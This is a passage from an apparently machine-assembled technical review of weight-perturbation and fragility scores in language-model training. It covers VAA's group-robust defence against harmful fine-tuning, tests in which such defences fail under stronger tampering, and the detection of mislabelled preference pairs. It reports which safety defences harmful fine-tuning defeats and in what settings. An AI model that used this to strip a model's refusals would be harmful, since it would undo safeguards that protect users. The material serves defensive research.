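where $\text{HS}_i^t$ is the mark at point $t$, $\text{HS}_i^0$ is the mark before the simulated fine-tuning, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If an answer starts out safe and is harmful at three of five points, the count is 3. Examples with a count above zero form the vulnerable group, and the rest form the "invulnerable" group.

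This grouping doesn't use adversarial weight perturbation. Chen and colleagues linked it to fragility separately, by plotting the loss around the aligned model's weights. The loss on the vulnerable group was more sensitive to weight changes, which fits the idea that fragile examples are forgotten first when fine-tuning changes the weights. But the plots compare two groups, so they don't show whether a fragility score could identify individual vulnerable examples. One test would be to score every example and compare the ranking with the forgetting counts. If they agreed closely, the much shorter scoring procedure could replace the simulated fine-tuning.

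The rule for grouping has two weaknesses. First, an example whose answer was harmful from the start can never count as forgotten, so the rule puts it in the invulnerable group even though the model never learned it. Second, a single harmful mark puts an example in the vulnerable group, so random classifier errors misplace more examples as the number of checks grows. If the classifier wrongly marked 2% of safe answers as harmful, independently each time, about 10% of stable examples would be in the vulnerable group after five checks, and about 33% after twenty.

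A developer doesn't know what customers will train on, so the method's usefulness depends on whether different kinds of fine-tuning erase the same examples. Chen and colleagues tested this with three tasks: SST-2 (judging whether film reviews are positive), GSM8K and AG News (sorting news by topic). When the data for each task included 10% harmful data, the sets of forgotten examples overlapped substantially. On SST-2, the sets also overlapped when the share of harmful data varied from 0% to 20%, although adding harmful data roughly doubled the number of forgotten examples.

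Chen and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of examples forgotten in all three settings by the size of the smallest forgotten set. This figure needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If three settings independently erased 20%, 40% and 40% of the examples, the overlap would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

### Training on the group that is doing worse

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group with a tenth of the examples has only a tenth of the say. VAA instead uses group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the objective of whichever group is doing worst:

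$$\min_w\ \max_q\ \sum_i q_i f_i(w)$$

Here $q$ is a set of probabilities, one per group, and the maximum puts all of the probability on the group with the highest $f_i$. Chen and colleagues define that group objective as

$$f_i(w)=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(w)+\lambda\,\ell_i(w+\epsilon_i)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the group's loss and $\epsilon_i$ is the one-step perturbation from the first section, computed from the gradient of a batch drawn from that group alone. An equivalent form is the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times the rise in loss under the perturbation. A group can therefore count as hard because the model fits it badly or because small weight changes hurt it.

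The mixing factor $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns the safe responses and later learns to keep them when its weights change. Suppose the vulnerable group has a loss of 0.8 at the current weights and 1.6 at the perturbed ones. Its objective is 0.8 at the start, 1.2 halfway through and 1.6 at the end. If the other group has a loss of 0.3 at the current weights and 0.5 at the perturbed ones, its objective halfway through is 0.4.

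Chen and colleagues apply the perturbation with a probability that rises from 0% to 100%. Only the perturbed steps need SAM's second backward pass, and they report that VAA uses an average of 1.5 times as much backpropagation as standard training. They report about 2 times for Vaccine and 3 times for Booster, two competing methods. The figure for VAA leaves out the compute used to simulate fine-tuning and repeatedly answer all the safety prompts.

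To approximate the maximum over groups, VAA keeps a running estimate of $q$. Each step draws one group according to these probabilities, trains on a batch from it and then updates $q$:

$$q_i\leftarrow\frac{q_i\,e^{\eta r_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta r_j}},\qquad r_i=\begin{cases}f_i/q_i & \text{if the step drew group } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Take the halfway objectives of 1.2 and 0.4, with both probabilities at 0.5 and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 (again invented).

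- If the step draws the vulnerable group, $r$ is 1.2/0.5 = 2.4. The group's unscaled weight becomes $0.5\,e^{0.24}=0.636$, the other stays at 0.5, and dividing by their sum gives the vulnerable group a new probability of 0.560.
- If the step draws the other group, $r$ is 0.8 and that group's weight becomes $0.5\,e^{0.08}=0.542$. The vulnerable group's probability falls to 0.480.

Drawing a group always raises its own probability, because the losses are never negative. The harder group's probability rises only on average, here from 0.5 to 0.520. Dividing by $q_i$ compensates for a group being drawn rarely, but it can also make the probabilities jump. If the vulnerable group's probability were 0.1, one draw would raise it to 0.27. Chen and colleagues used batches of eight examples, so one unusual batch could cause such a jump.

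Sampling both groups with equal probability already favours examples in the smaller group. If 400 of 2,000 examples are vulnerable, each vulnerable example is drawn four times as often as each of the others. VAA starts with equal probabilities, so it has this effect from the first step.

The ideal solution need not give every group the same objective, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. If one group stays harder even when the model trains on nothing else, the sampler ends up drawing almost only that group and the gap remains. One intermediate formula in their derivation also has a sign error, and implementing it directly would favour the easier group. The final update and the pseudocode have the right sign, and the code is public.

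### Results and ablations

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Llama model on 2,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned all of its weights on each of four tasks, with 10% harmful data. The fourth task used AlpacaEval's instructions. The researchers compared VAA with standard safety training and three other defences. Vaccine perturbs the model's internal representations during safety training, RepNoise makes its representations of harmful text resemble noise, and Booster limits how much the model would learn from a simulated training step on harmful data. The table gives harmful scores, in percent, on harmful prompts not in the training data.

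| Later task | Standard | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster | VAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 32.87 | 27.89 | 27.69 | 25.90 | 20.00 |
| AG News | 33.07 | 27.29 | 30.28 | 31.87 | 21.12 |
| GSM8K | 41.63 | 41.83 | 34.66 | 41.04 | 31.08 |
| AlpacaEval | 30.48 | 34.66 | 32.47 | 40.24 | 27.09 |
| Average | 34.51 | 32.92 | 31.28 | 34.76 | 24.82 |

VAA has the lowest score on every task, and its average task accuracy is about the same as with standard training (56.8% against 56.2%). With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 3.4-point improvement on AlpacaEval is weak evidence, while the improvements of 10 to 13 points on the other tasks are stronger evidence. That error reflects only the choice of prompts, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated training runs.

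VAA lowered the harmful score from 23.11 to 12.35 when the SST-2 fine-tuning data was entirely harmless, and from 38.84 to 25.30 when 20% of the data was harmful. Even with VAA, harmful data made the model worse.

VAA's advantage seems to arise early. After one pass over the SST-2 data, the harmful score was 27.69 with standard training and 14.60 with VAA. After five passes, both scores were a little over 5 points higher. VAA may have reduced the damage done in the first pass, or its model may have been safer before fine-tuning started. The published tables begin after the first pass, so they don't show which explanation is right. Repeating the count of forgotten safety examples on a model trained with VAA would show more directly whether the method protects the examples it targets.

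The ablations, all on SST-2 with 10% harmful data, show what the groups add.

| Version of VAA | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 20.00 |
| 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.08 |
| No groups | 26.42 |
| Fixed sampling, by inverse group frequency | 28.64 |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.26 |
| Other group only | 33.98 |

If the version without groups still perturbs the weights, as its name suggests, then the perturbation accounts for about half of the improvement over standard training (32.87 to 26.42) and the groups account for the other half (26.42 to 20.00). Training on the vulnerable group alone works better than training on the other group alone, but both work worse than training on all the examples without groups, so fragile safety examples are not enough by themselves.

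The result for fixed sampling is harder to explain, because it also favours the smaller group but did worse than training without groups. Repeating vulnerable examples more often may therefore not help on its own. Chen and colleagues attribute the adaptive sampler's success to its ability to adjust as the groups' losses change. A test with random groups of the same sizes would check whether it matters which examples are labelled vulnerable, or whether any sampler that favours the group with the higher loss would work as well.

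The groups also transferred to another model. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the groups they had found using Llama, and after five passes of later fine-tuning its harmful score was 22.11, compared with 33.07 with standard training. Reusing the groups saves a developer from repeating the simulation for each model. However, Chen and colleagues did not report results for Qwen without the groups, so the perturbation may account for part or even most of the improvement.

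All of this evidence comes from two 7B models and from sorting examples into only two groups, so an example that turned harmful once is treated like one that turned harmful every time. The safety examples, harmful fine-tuning examples and test prompts also all come from BeaverTails or an enriched version of it, and real customers' data will differ more. The amount of safety data also matters. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) found in *Pharmacist* that with T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that perturbs only selected layers, the harmful score fell from 64.30% with 1,000 safety examples to 51.30% with 5,000. VAA's gain over standard training could shrink with a larger safety dataset, because rare kinds of request would appear more often in it.

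### Tests with stronger fine-tuning

No independent test of VAA under stronger fine-tuning appears to exist yet, but related defences have done poorly in tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied seven defences from the safety-training stage to three models with about 8 billion weights. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. For each kind of harmful fine-tuning or other tampering, they searched over settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general ability by no more than 10%. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, used one training recipe for all their later fine-tuning.

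Harmfulness averaged 0.85 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct under malicious tampering. Booster and three other defences stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on both this model and Qwen3-8B. TAR, a defence that trains against simulated tampering, lowered the Llama average to 0.79. T-Vaccine and one other method damaged the Llama models so badly that accuracy on a knowledge test fell below 10%, yet harmfulness still averaged at least 0.70.

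Booster helped against a weaker version of the fine-tuning, with only 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings for that case, it cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.56 to 0.41 in the Llama base model. Under full-strength fine-tuning, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 with the tuned settings. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that badly chosen settings can make Vaccine and Booster fail. A gain measured at one strength of fine-tuning, like VAA's, may therefore be a poor guide to the gain at another.

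One reason may be that a single gradient step is a poor stand-in for hundreds of steps of real fine-tuning. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, whose loss has the same form as VAA's group objective, with the mixing factor fixed at 0.5. Its perturbation is the total weight change from 300 steps of simulated harmful fine-tuning, and it reuses this change for many training steps to save computation. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the mean attack success rates over five runs were:

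| Safety training | Harmful data similar to the simulation | Different harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 71.4% |

PATCHER did not give robust protection when the simulation ran for only 50 steps. VAA's perturbation takes only one step, which is a reason to doubt that it would give robust protection here, although VAA also has the groups and nobody has run the comparison. PATCHER's advantage mostly disappears in the last column. Simulated fine-tuning seems to protect best against the kind of fine-tuning it simulates, and VAA's groups could have the same limitation.

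Developers of newer defences report larger gains. For example, *OASIS* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports harmful scores about 60% below those of competing methods on four models and three of the tasks that VAA used. Outsiders may find such claims hard to check. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) excluded several recent defences from its comparison, partly because their developers had released no models. It adds that the developers' own results show that harmful fine-tuning can defeat these defences.

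The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), models trained with Vaccine and with Booster both refused every harmful prompt before fine-tuning on partly harmful data. Afterwards, the Vaccine model refused 30% and the Booster model 50%, although the Vaccine model's harm score had not changed. A separate moderation score rated the Vaccine model's answers as slightly safer. A model can stop refusing and still give answers that a classifier labels harmless, so VAA's harmful scores do not show how often the model still refuses after fine-tuning.

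Averages can also hide a wide spread. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) tested Booster on Qwen-3.5-4B with half of the fine-tuning data harmful. The overall harmful score was 0.674, but scores ranged from 0.155 at the tenth percentile to 0.949 at the ninetieth. Since VAA aims to make forgetting more even, its evaluation should also break down scores, for instance by type of request.

### Selecting safety examples and repairing refusals

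Pharmacist also uses a change to the model's weights to choose safety examples, but it selects useful examples rather than fragile ones. It simulates a training step on weighted safety examples, followed by a step on harmful data, and measures the resulting model's loss on held-out safety examples. It then gives more weight to the examples whose training gradients would lower that loss most. With 5,000 examples and standard training, the selected set gave a harmful score of 61%, against 65% for a random set. A fragile example could rank low if training on it does little to protect other examples.

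If the provider runs the later fine-tuning, it can also mix safety examples into the customer's data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) examines which safety examples work best and finds that clear refusals and coverage of many types of harm are important. This suggests checking whether the examples in VAA's vulnerable group mostly come from a few rarely covered types of request. If they do, collecting more examples of those types might work as well as sampling the existing ones more often.

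Repairing a model after fine-tuning may be easier still. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after 5,000. They tested this only after harmless fine-tuning. A company that hosts its customers' models could apply such a repair before releasing each one, and should compare it with VAA on cost and safety. The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce the repair, because anyone can fine-tune a copy and skip it.

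## Telling mislabelled examples from hard and rare ones

Whether a fragile example should get less weight, as in GAPO, or more, as in VAA, depends on why it is fragile.

A pair's Anchor Gap depends mainly on the length of its margin gradient and on how well that gradient aligns with the batch. Wrong labels are only one influence on these. The log-probability of an unlikely token usually changes faster with the weights than that of a likely one, so a response in an unusual style, or one the model has barely learned, tends to have a long gradient even if its label is right. Consistent with this, Cho and colleagues found that before preference training began, the model gave higher average log-probabilities to the preferred responses in low-gap pairs.

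Response length also affects how fragile an example looks. Suppose every token contributes a gradient of the same size, at right angles to the others. SimPO averages over tokens, so a 400-token response has a gradient half as large as that of a 100-token response. DPO sums over tokens, so the longer response has a gradient twice as large. A long response can therefore look stable under SimPO's margin and fragile under DPO's.

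| Possible cause | Why the score may be high | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The model has fitted the pair against the evidence of similar pairs | New reviewers choose the other response |
| Rare but correct case | Few other pairs support the same preference | Reviewers confirm the label, and the data contain few similar prompts |
| Hard or ambiguous case | The preference rests on small differences | Reviewers disagree with one another |
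| Long or unusual response | Length and unlikely tokens affect the gradient | The pair no longer stands out among responses of similar length and probability |
| Barely learned example | Its tokens are still unlikely | The score falls after more training on similar examples |

### How many flipped labels the Anchor Gap finds

Cho and colleagues flipped a random 20% of preference labels, trained with GAPO and tracked the weights of 2,000 pairs at five points during the first pass over the data. By the end, flipped pairs had an average weight about 17% lower than clean pairs. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% had flipped labels, compared with 16.9% among the fifth with the highest. If exactly 400 of the 2,000 pairs had flipped labels, the counts were:

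| GAPO weight | Flipped | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Middle three fifths | 212 | 988 | 1,200 |
| Highest fifth | 68 | 332 | 400 |

The lowest and highest fifths differ by about 13 points, with a standard error of about 3, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. But the weight is a weak detector of flipped pairs. Interpolating between the three groups suggests that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a lower weight than a randomly chosen clean pair about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

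A filter that dropped the lowest-weight fifth would remove 30% of the flipped pairs, but 70% of the pairs it discarded would be clean. The flip rate in the remaining data would fall only from 20% to 17.5%. Swapping the labels in that fifth instead would correct 120 pairs and corrupt 280, raising the flip rate to 28%. If 5% of labels were wrong, and flipped and clean pairs fell into the low-weight group at the same rates as before, only about 8% of that group would be mislabelled, down from 30%.

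Reducing the weight of these pairs makes more sense than dropping them. Under the $1-2p$ rule for random flips, the expected updates from the lowest and highest fifths still point in the right direction, but are only 40% and 66% as long, respectively, as they would be with clean data. If the pairs were otherwise alike, giving the lowest fifth about 60% of the highest fifth's weight would maximize the signal-to-noise ratio.

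GAPO's weights reduce the influence of flipped pairs only slightly. When flipped pairs count 17% less, their share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 17%. The gap in weight between flipped and correct pairs also grows gradually, so it is largest at the end of the pass, when a one-pass run has no training left to benefit from it. The effect seems too small to explain much robustness to noise. On Mistral, GAPO's lead over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.6 points without flipped pairs and 2.7 points with 20% of pairs flipped.

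The test may understate how well the gap finds real errors, because the original data probably contained wrong labels, and flipping a wrong label makes it right. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, 20% of the planted flips would be correct and 20% of the supposedly clean pairs would be wrong. The measured difference between the groups would be 60% of the true difference. A 20% error rate is plausible because Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, cite an estimate that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy.

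Cho and colleagues also did not report a baseline for the diagnostic, such as how many reversed pairs they would have found by taking those with the lowest margins or the largest gradients. Reversed pairs tend to end up with negative margins, so ranking by margin might find them at least as well without any perturbation.

### Training on only the stable or the fragile pairs

In another experiment, Cho and colleagues computed each pair's gap once, before preference training. They then trained models with SimPO on the pairs with the lowest gaps, the pairs with the highest gaps, or a random selection, using the same settings each time. They chose SimPO to avoid testing GAPO's score with GAPO itself. They measured accuracy on 2,000 validation pairs and KL drift, which is how far a model's output probabilities moved from the starting model's.

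| Measure | Share of data used | Low gap | Random | High gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 30% | 62.1% | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| Validation accuracy | 50% | 67.6% | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| Validation accuracy | 70% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30% | 13.8 | 12.8 | 9.8 |
| GSM8K | 30% | 56.2 | 54.3 | 54.8 |
| KL drift | 30% | 0.056 | 0.180 | 0.197 |
| KL drift | 50% | 0.135 | 0.247 | 0.262 |
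| KL drift | 70% | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.338 |

Low-gap data scored best throughout. Cho and colleagues describe random data as intermediate and high-gap data as weakest. That is true on AlpacaEval 2, but high-gap data beat random data on GSM8K and on validation accuracy at all three sizes.

Most of the accuracy differences are within sampling error. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.1 points for an accuracy of 62% and about 1.5 points for the difference between two independent accuracies. Testing both models on the same pairs reduces the standard error of the difference, to about 0.9 points if exactly one model is right on 15% of pairs. High-gap data beat random data by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. So could low-gap data's 1.1-point leads at the two smaller sizes. The 2.3-point lead at 70% is harder to attribute to the choice of validation pairs, although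 these estimates leave out variation between training runs.

On AlpacaEval 2, low-gap data's one-point lead over random data is also within sampling error. High-gap data's three-point deficit is about two standard errors, so the evidence that high-gap data is worse is stronger than the evidence that low-gap data is better. Oddly, the accuracies of the low-gap and high-gap sets differ more at 70% than at 30% or 50%, even though the two sets share 57% of their pairs at 70% and none at the smaller sizes.

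Training on low-gap data also changed the model less at every subset size. At 30%, the model drifted less than a third as far as it did with random data. Half of the training steps on high-gap data had a gradient norm above 100, compared with none on low-gap data. A learning rate that suited the low-gap pairs may have been too high for the high-gap pairs, and smaller changes to the model may have helped preserve its mathematical ability. Tuning the learning rate separately for each subset, or comparing models with equal drift, would test these explanations. The low-gap models still learned preferences, since their validation accuracy was at least as good as that of the other models.

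The high-gap pairs were also learnable, since they produced the largest falls in training loss and the largest validation margins. Cho and colleagues didn't deliberately flip any labels in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the high-gap pairs were mislabelled, unusual or harder for the model at that learning rate.

### How SAM resists wrong labels

Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, attribute SAM's resistance to wrong labels to the order in which a model learns its examples. Correctly labelled examples mostly agree with one another, so the model fits them first and memorises the wrong labels later. Its accuracy on clean test data peaks between these two stages. SAM fits more of the correct examples before it starts to memorise the wrong ones, so its peak is higher.

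Baek and colleagues studied the version of SAM with per-example perturbations. For a linear classifier, they show that SAM multiplies an example's gradient by

$$\frac{\sigma(-z+\rho\|x\|_2)}{\sigma(-z)}$$

where $x$ is the input and $z$ is the classifier's output in favour of the given label. If $\rho\|x\|_2=1$, the factor is 2.5 for a well-fitted example with $z=3$ and only 1.03 for a badly fitted one with $z=-3$. Early in training, the well-fitted examples are mostly the correctly labelled ones, and SAM keeps their gradients from fading as quickly.

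In deep networks, this reweighting mattered little. An example's gradient is the product of how far the output is from the label and how the output depends on the weights (the Jacobian). Baek and colleagues applied SAM's perturbation to each of these factors separately while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels.

| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.5% |
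| Perturbation in the output error only | 54.1% |
| Perturbation in the Jacobian only | 69.2% |
| Full per-example SAM | 69.5% |
| Ordinary training with a penalty on the last layer | 60.8% |

The Jacobian accounts for nearly all the gain. In a two-layer linear network, perturbing it approximately penalises large activations and large last-layer weights. This keeps the outputs small, so correctly labelled examples retain some loss after the model fits them, and wrongly labelled ones cannot reach a very high loss. Adding a similar penalty to ordinary training recovered about half the gain.

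Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024), in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, looked at individual entries of the gradient. Suppose two examples of the same class share a feature, but one is mislabelled, and the model gives each an 88% probability of belonging to its true class. On the shared feature, the correctly labelled example pushes with a strength of 0.12 and the mislabelled one pushes the other way with 0.88, a net push of 0.76 towards the wrong label. With $\rho\|x\|_2=1$, SAM raises the two strengths to 0.27 and 0.95, but the net push falls to 0.68.

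On CIFAR-10 with half the labels corrupted, SAM shrank 35–45% of the gradient entries in this way. The shrunken part of the gradient increasingly resembled the gradient of the wrongly labelled examples, with cosine similarity peaking at about 0.7. When Luong and colleagues restored those entries to their ordinary values, the model memorised nearly 80% of the wrong labels by the end of training, against about 30% with SAM. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training examples hardly changed. Their method, SANER, shrinks the same entries further.

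These results are compatible with those of Baek and colleagues. Luong and colleagues derive the shrinkage from the output error in a linear model, but their deep-network test restores whole gradient entries, which also include the effect of the Jacobian. The test therefore doesn't show whether the shrinkage comes from the output error or the Jacobian.

Both papers suggest that it matters when in training a fragility score is measured. A mislabelled example's score could change once the model has memorised it, so comparing scores from several checkpoints is safer than relying on one.

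### Seeking out sensitive examples

In active learning, developers have a large pool of unlabelled examples and can label only some of them. *SAAL* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) selects the examples with the highest loss after an adversarial weight perturbation. Computing a loss requires a label, so *SAAL* uses pseudo-labels in place of the unknown true ones. A high perturbed loss can reflect a poor fit as well as fragility. Youngjae Cho also worked on GAPO, which reduces the weight of sensitive examples instead of selecting them. In related work, *Querying Easily Flip-flopped Samples for Deep Active Learning* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) requests labels for the examples whose predicted class changes most easily.

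*SAMOSA* (Kim, Khanna and Agiollo, 2025) compares two models, one trained ordinarily and one with SAM. It scores each example by summing the absolute differences between the two models' class probabilities. If one model gives "ship" 0.9 and "aeroplane" 0.1, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.6. The method is for pools that also contain irrelevant classes, so it first discards the examples that either model assigns to an "unknown" class, then requests labels for the remaining examples with the highest scores.

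SAMOSA is meant to find rare but correct cases, such as kayaks in a class of mostly ferries. Its theory shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the two models have almost the same error rate on typical examples but differ by about 10 percentage points or more on atypical ones. The method improved accuracy by up to 3% over earlier methods. In the middle of training, high-scoring images lay near the boundaries between classes, but late in training, when the loss was close to zero, they were mostly outliers with little effect on generalisation.

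Active learning can favour sensitive examples more safely than preference training can, because a person labels each example after it is selected. A sensitive example in an existing dataset already has a label, and it may be sensitive because that label is wrong.

### Choosing between less and more weight

The methods differ in what they perturb, how far they trust the labels, and which failure they aim to prevent.

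| Method | What it perturbs or compares | Trust in the labels | Failure it aims to prevent | Treatment of sensitive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO | One model's weights, shared by the batch | Limited | Learning from unreliable preferences | Less weight in the update |
| δ-SAM | One model's weights, shared by the batch | High | Poor generalisation from a sharp loss | More influence on the perturbation, equal weight in the update |
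| VAA | Weights after simulated fine-tuning, then weights perturbed for each group | High | Loss of refusals in later fine-tuning | More training |
| SAAL | One model's weights | A person will provide the label | Spending the labelling budget on uninformative examples | Selected for labelling |
| SAMOSA | An ordinary and a SAM-trained model | A person will provide the label | Missing atypical examples | Selected for labelling |

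Let $q$ be the probability that a fragile example has a wrong label, and suppose that training on a wrong label does $h$ times as much harm as training on a right one does good. Training on the example then helps on average if $1-q>qh$. About 30% of labels were flipped in the fifth of examples that GAPO gave the lowest weights, so training on those examples helps on average if $h$ is below 2.3. A developer who has checked a set of refusals by hand might put $q$ at 2%, and training on them would then help if $h$ is below 49. So VAA's extra training on safety examples and GAPO's caution about preference pairs can both be reasonable.

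A developer can also treat reversed and ambiguous pairs differently, as wDPO does. In a safety dataset, Liu and colleagues found some pairs in which a reward model scored the rejected response higher, and many others in which the two scores were nearly equal. Changing the label makes sense for the first group, but neither label would be very informative for the second. A single weight based on fragility does not distinguish the two groups.

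A small set of trusted examples can help estimate whether a label is right. Zhang and colleagues measure the loss on a training example with and without trusted examples in the prompt, and give more weight to examples whose loss falls most when the trusted ones are present. If a fragile pair's loss drops from 1.2 to 0.8, that is evidence that its label is right, while a rise to 1.4 is evidence that it is wrong. Combining this change in loss with the Anchor Gap might separate rare correct pairs from mislabelled ones, although a trusted set with nothing similar to a rare pair would give little information about it.

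Giving difficult examples more weight has risks even when their labels are right. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a model in stages on general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. At each stage they selected a quarter of the data by one of several rules. The table gives scores averaged over three seeds. Forgetting is the average drop from a model's best earlier scores.

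| Selection rule | Current task | Forgetting | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 4.8 | 49.8 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 8.6 | 43.2 |
| Gradient-based | 62.4 | 9.4 | 41.7 |

Selecting examples by loss or gradient produced the best results on the current task but caused the most forgetting. These selections also covered a narrower range of skills than random ones. Fragility scores depend partly on gradient length, so selecting fragile examples could have the same side effect.

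### A procedure for validating the scores

A developer can test whether the scores are useful on their own data as follows.

1. **Plant known errors.** Swap the responses in a random 5% of pairs, keep a list, and train on the altered data. Swapping labels only when scoring is not a valid test, because at fixed weights and with a fixed perturbation it just reverses the sign of each gap. With 500 planted flips, a detection rate of 30% has a standard error of about 2 points. Plant some systematic errors as well, such as a preference for shorter responses, in a separate run. Real mistakes are rarely random.

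2. **Compare with simpler scores.** At several checkpoints, count the planted flips in the most fragile fifth, and do the same for the fifth with the highest loss, the lowest margins and the longest gradients. Repeat the comparison within groups of similar response length. If the margin finds as many flips as the Anchor Gap, use the margin, which needs no extra passes.

3. **Have people review both extremes.** Draw about 200 pairs each from the most and least fragile fifths, without the planted flips. Mix them together, randomise the order of the responses, and hide the scores and original labels. Two reviewers should judge each pair independently and be allowed to answer that neither response is clearly better. At this size, a difference in error rates like GAPO's 30% against 17% would be about three standard errors. The answers also show how many fragile pairs are ambiguous rather than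 wrong.

4. **Check rare groups.** Compare each group's share of the most fragile fifth with its share of the whole dataset, by topic, language and type of request. If correct refusals of dangerous requests make up 2% of the data but 8% of that fifth, dropping the fifth would remove 80% of them. Have people check such groups in full before reducing their weight.

5. **Retrain with several seeds.** Compare less weight, equal weight and more weight for fragile examples, using at least three seeds each and similar tuning. Include a run that shuffles the weights among the examples. Report KL drift, results for the rare groups and performance after a further round of fine-tuning, as well as the main benchmark. If the shuffled weights do as well as the originals, the scores have not helped to choose which examples to trust.

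## When sensitivity scores are comparable and whether they predict generalisation

Sensitivity is hard to compare between models because many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. This makes it hard for a developer to support the claim, for example, that one model's preferences are firmer than another's, or that a model with low average sensitivity will do better on new data.

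### The rescaling objection

Suppose a model with two weights outputs $w_1w_2x$. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is $(w_2x,\ w_1x)$, so at $x=1$ its length is 1.41 for (1, 1) and 10.0 for (10, 0.1). If the output is a margin, the worst perturbation of length 0.05 lowers it from 1 to 0.93 for (1, 1) and from 1 to 0.50 for (10, 0.1). For (20, 0.05), a perturbation of the same length can bring the second weight almost to zero and remove nearly all of the margin.

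Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) turned this into a general objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They studied networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying one layer's weights by any $\alpha>0$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, but it divides the earlier layer's gradient by $\alpha$ and multiplies the later layer's by $\alpha$.

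Three common definitions of flatness fail under this rescaling. If flatness means low curvature, any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent copy with arbitrarily large curvature. If it means a low worst-case loss within a fixed radius, rescaling can shrink a layer until its norm equals the radius. A perturbation can then set the whole layer to zero, making the network give the same output for every input. If flatness means the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, that volume is infinite for every minimum, so all minima are equally flat.

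The objection shows that sharpness can differ between models that compute the same function, but not that ordinary training produces such differences. Dinh and colleagues accept that the minima found by standard training tend to be flatter when they generalise well. Models that start from the same weights and are trained the same way may also have similar scalings.

The objection applies only to properties of the function, such as its accuracy on new data. Later training acts on the weights, so their scaling matters there. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on the output at $x=1$ lowers it by about $2\eta$ with the weights (1, 1) and about $100\eta$ with (10, 0.1). A score that depends on scaling may therefore be the right one for predicting how much fine-tuning will disturb an example.

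### How rescaling can reorder examples

Rescaling can also change which of two examples looks more fragile. Take a network with two hidden units and output $a_1u_1x_1+a_2u_2x_2$, and let all four weights be 1. Example A has input (1, 0) and a margin of 1, and example B has input (0, 2) and a margin of 2. Now multiply $u_1$ by 10 and divide $a_1$ by 10. Every output stays the same, but the first-order falls in margin at a radius of 0.05 change as follows:

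| Perturbation | A, original weights | B, original weights | A, rescaled | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's own | 0.071 | 0.141 | 0.500 | 0.141 |
| Shared by both | 0.032 | 0.126 | 0.481 | 0.038 |

B is more fragile than A with the original weights but less fragile with the rescaled ones. Rescaling also shrinks B's fall under the shared perturbation, even though it changes none of the weights B uses, because A now dominates the batch direction.

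Comparing examples within one checkpoint therefore doesn't completely remove the problem. The ranking correctly describes how those weights respond to a perturbation, but different weights that compute the same function could give a different ranking. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about the loss surface, attributing its shape partly to how the weights represent the function.

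Reordering a layer's hidden units also leaves the function unchanged. It doesn't affect the scores, because it only moves the same numbers to different positions. But a perturbation direction computed for one model may be meaningless in another, because units with the same role may be in different positions.

### Symmetries in transformers

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the model's function the same. Rescaling a ReLU unit is one example. Many transformers use the GeLU activation, which doesn't have this rescaling symmetry. Llama-style models multiply two branches together in each feed-forward layer, and one of the branches is linear, so multiplying that branch's weights by 10 and dividing the next matrix by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged.

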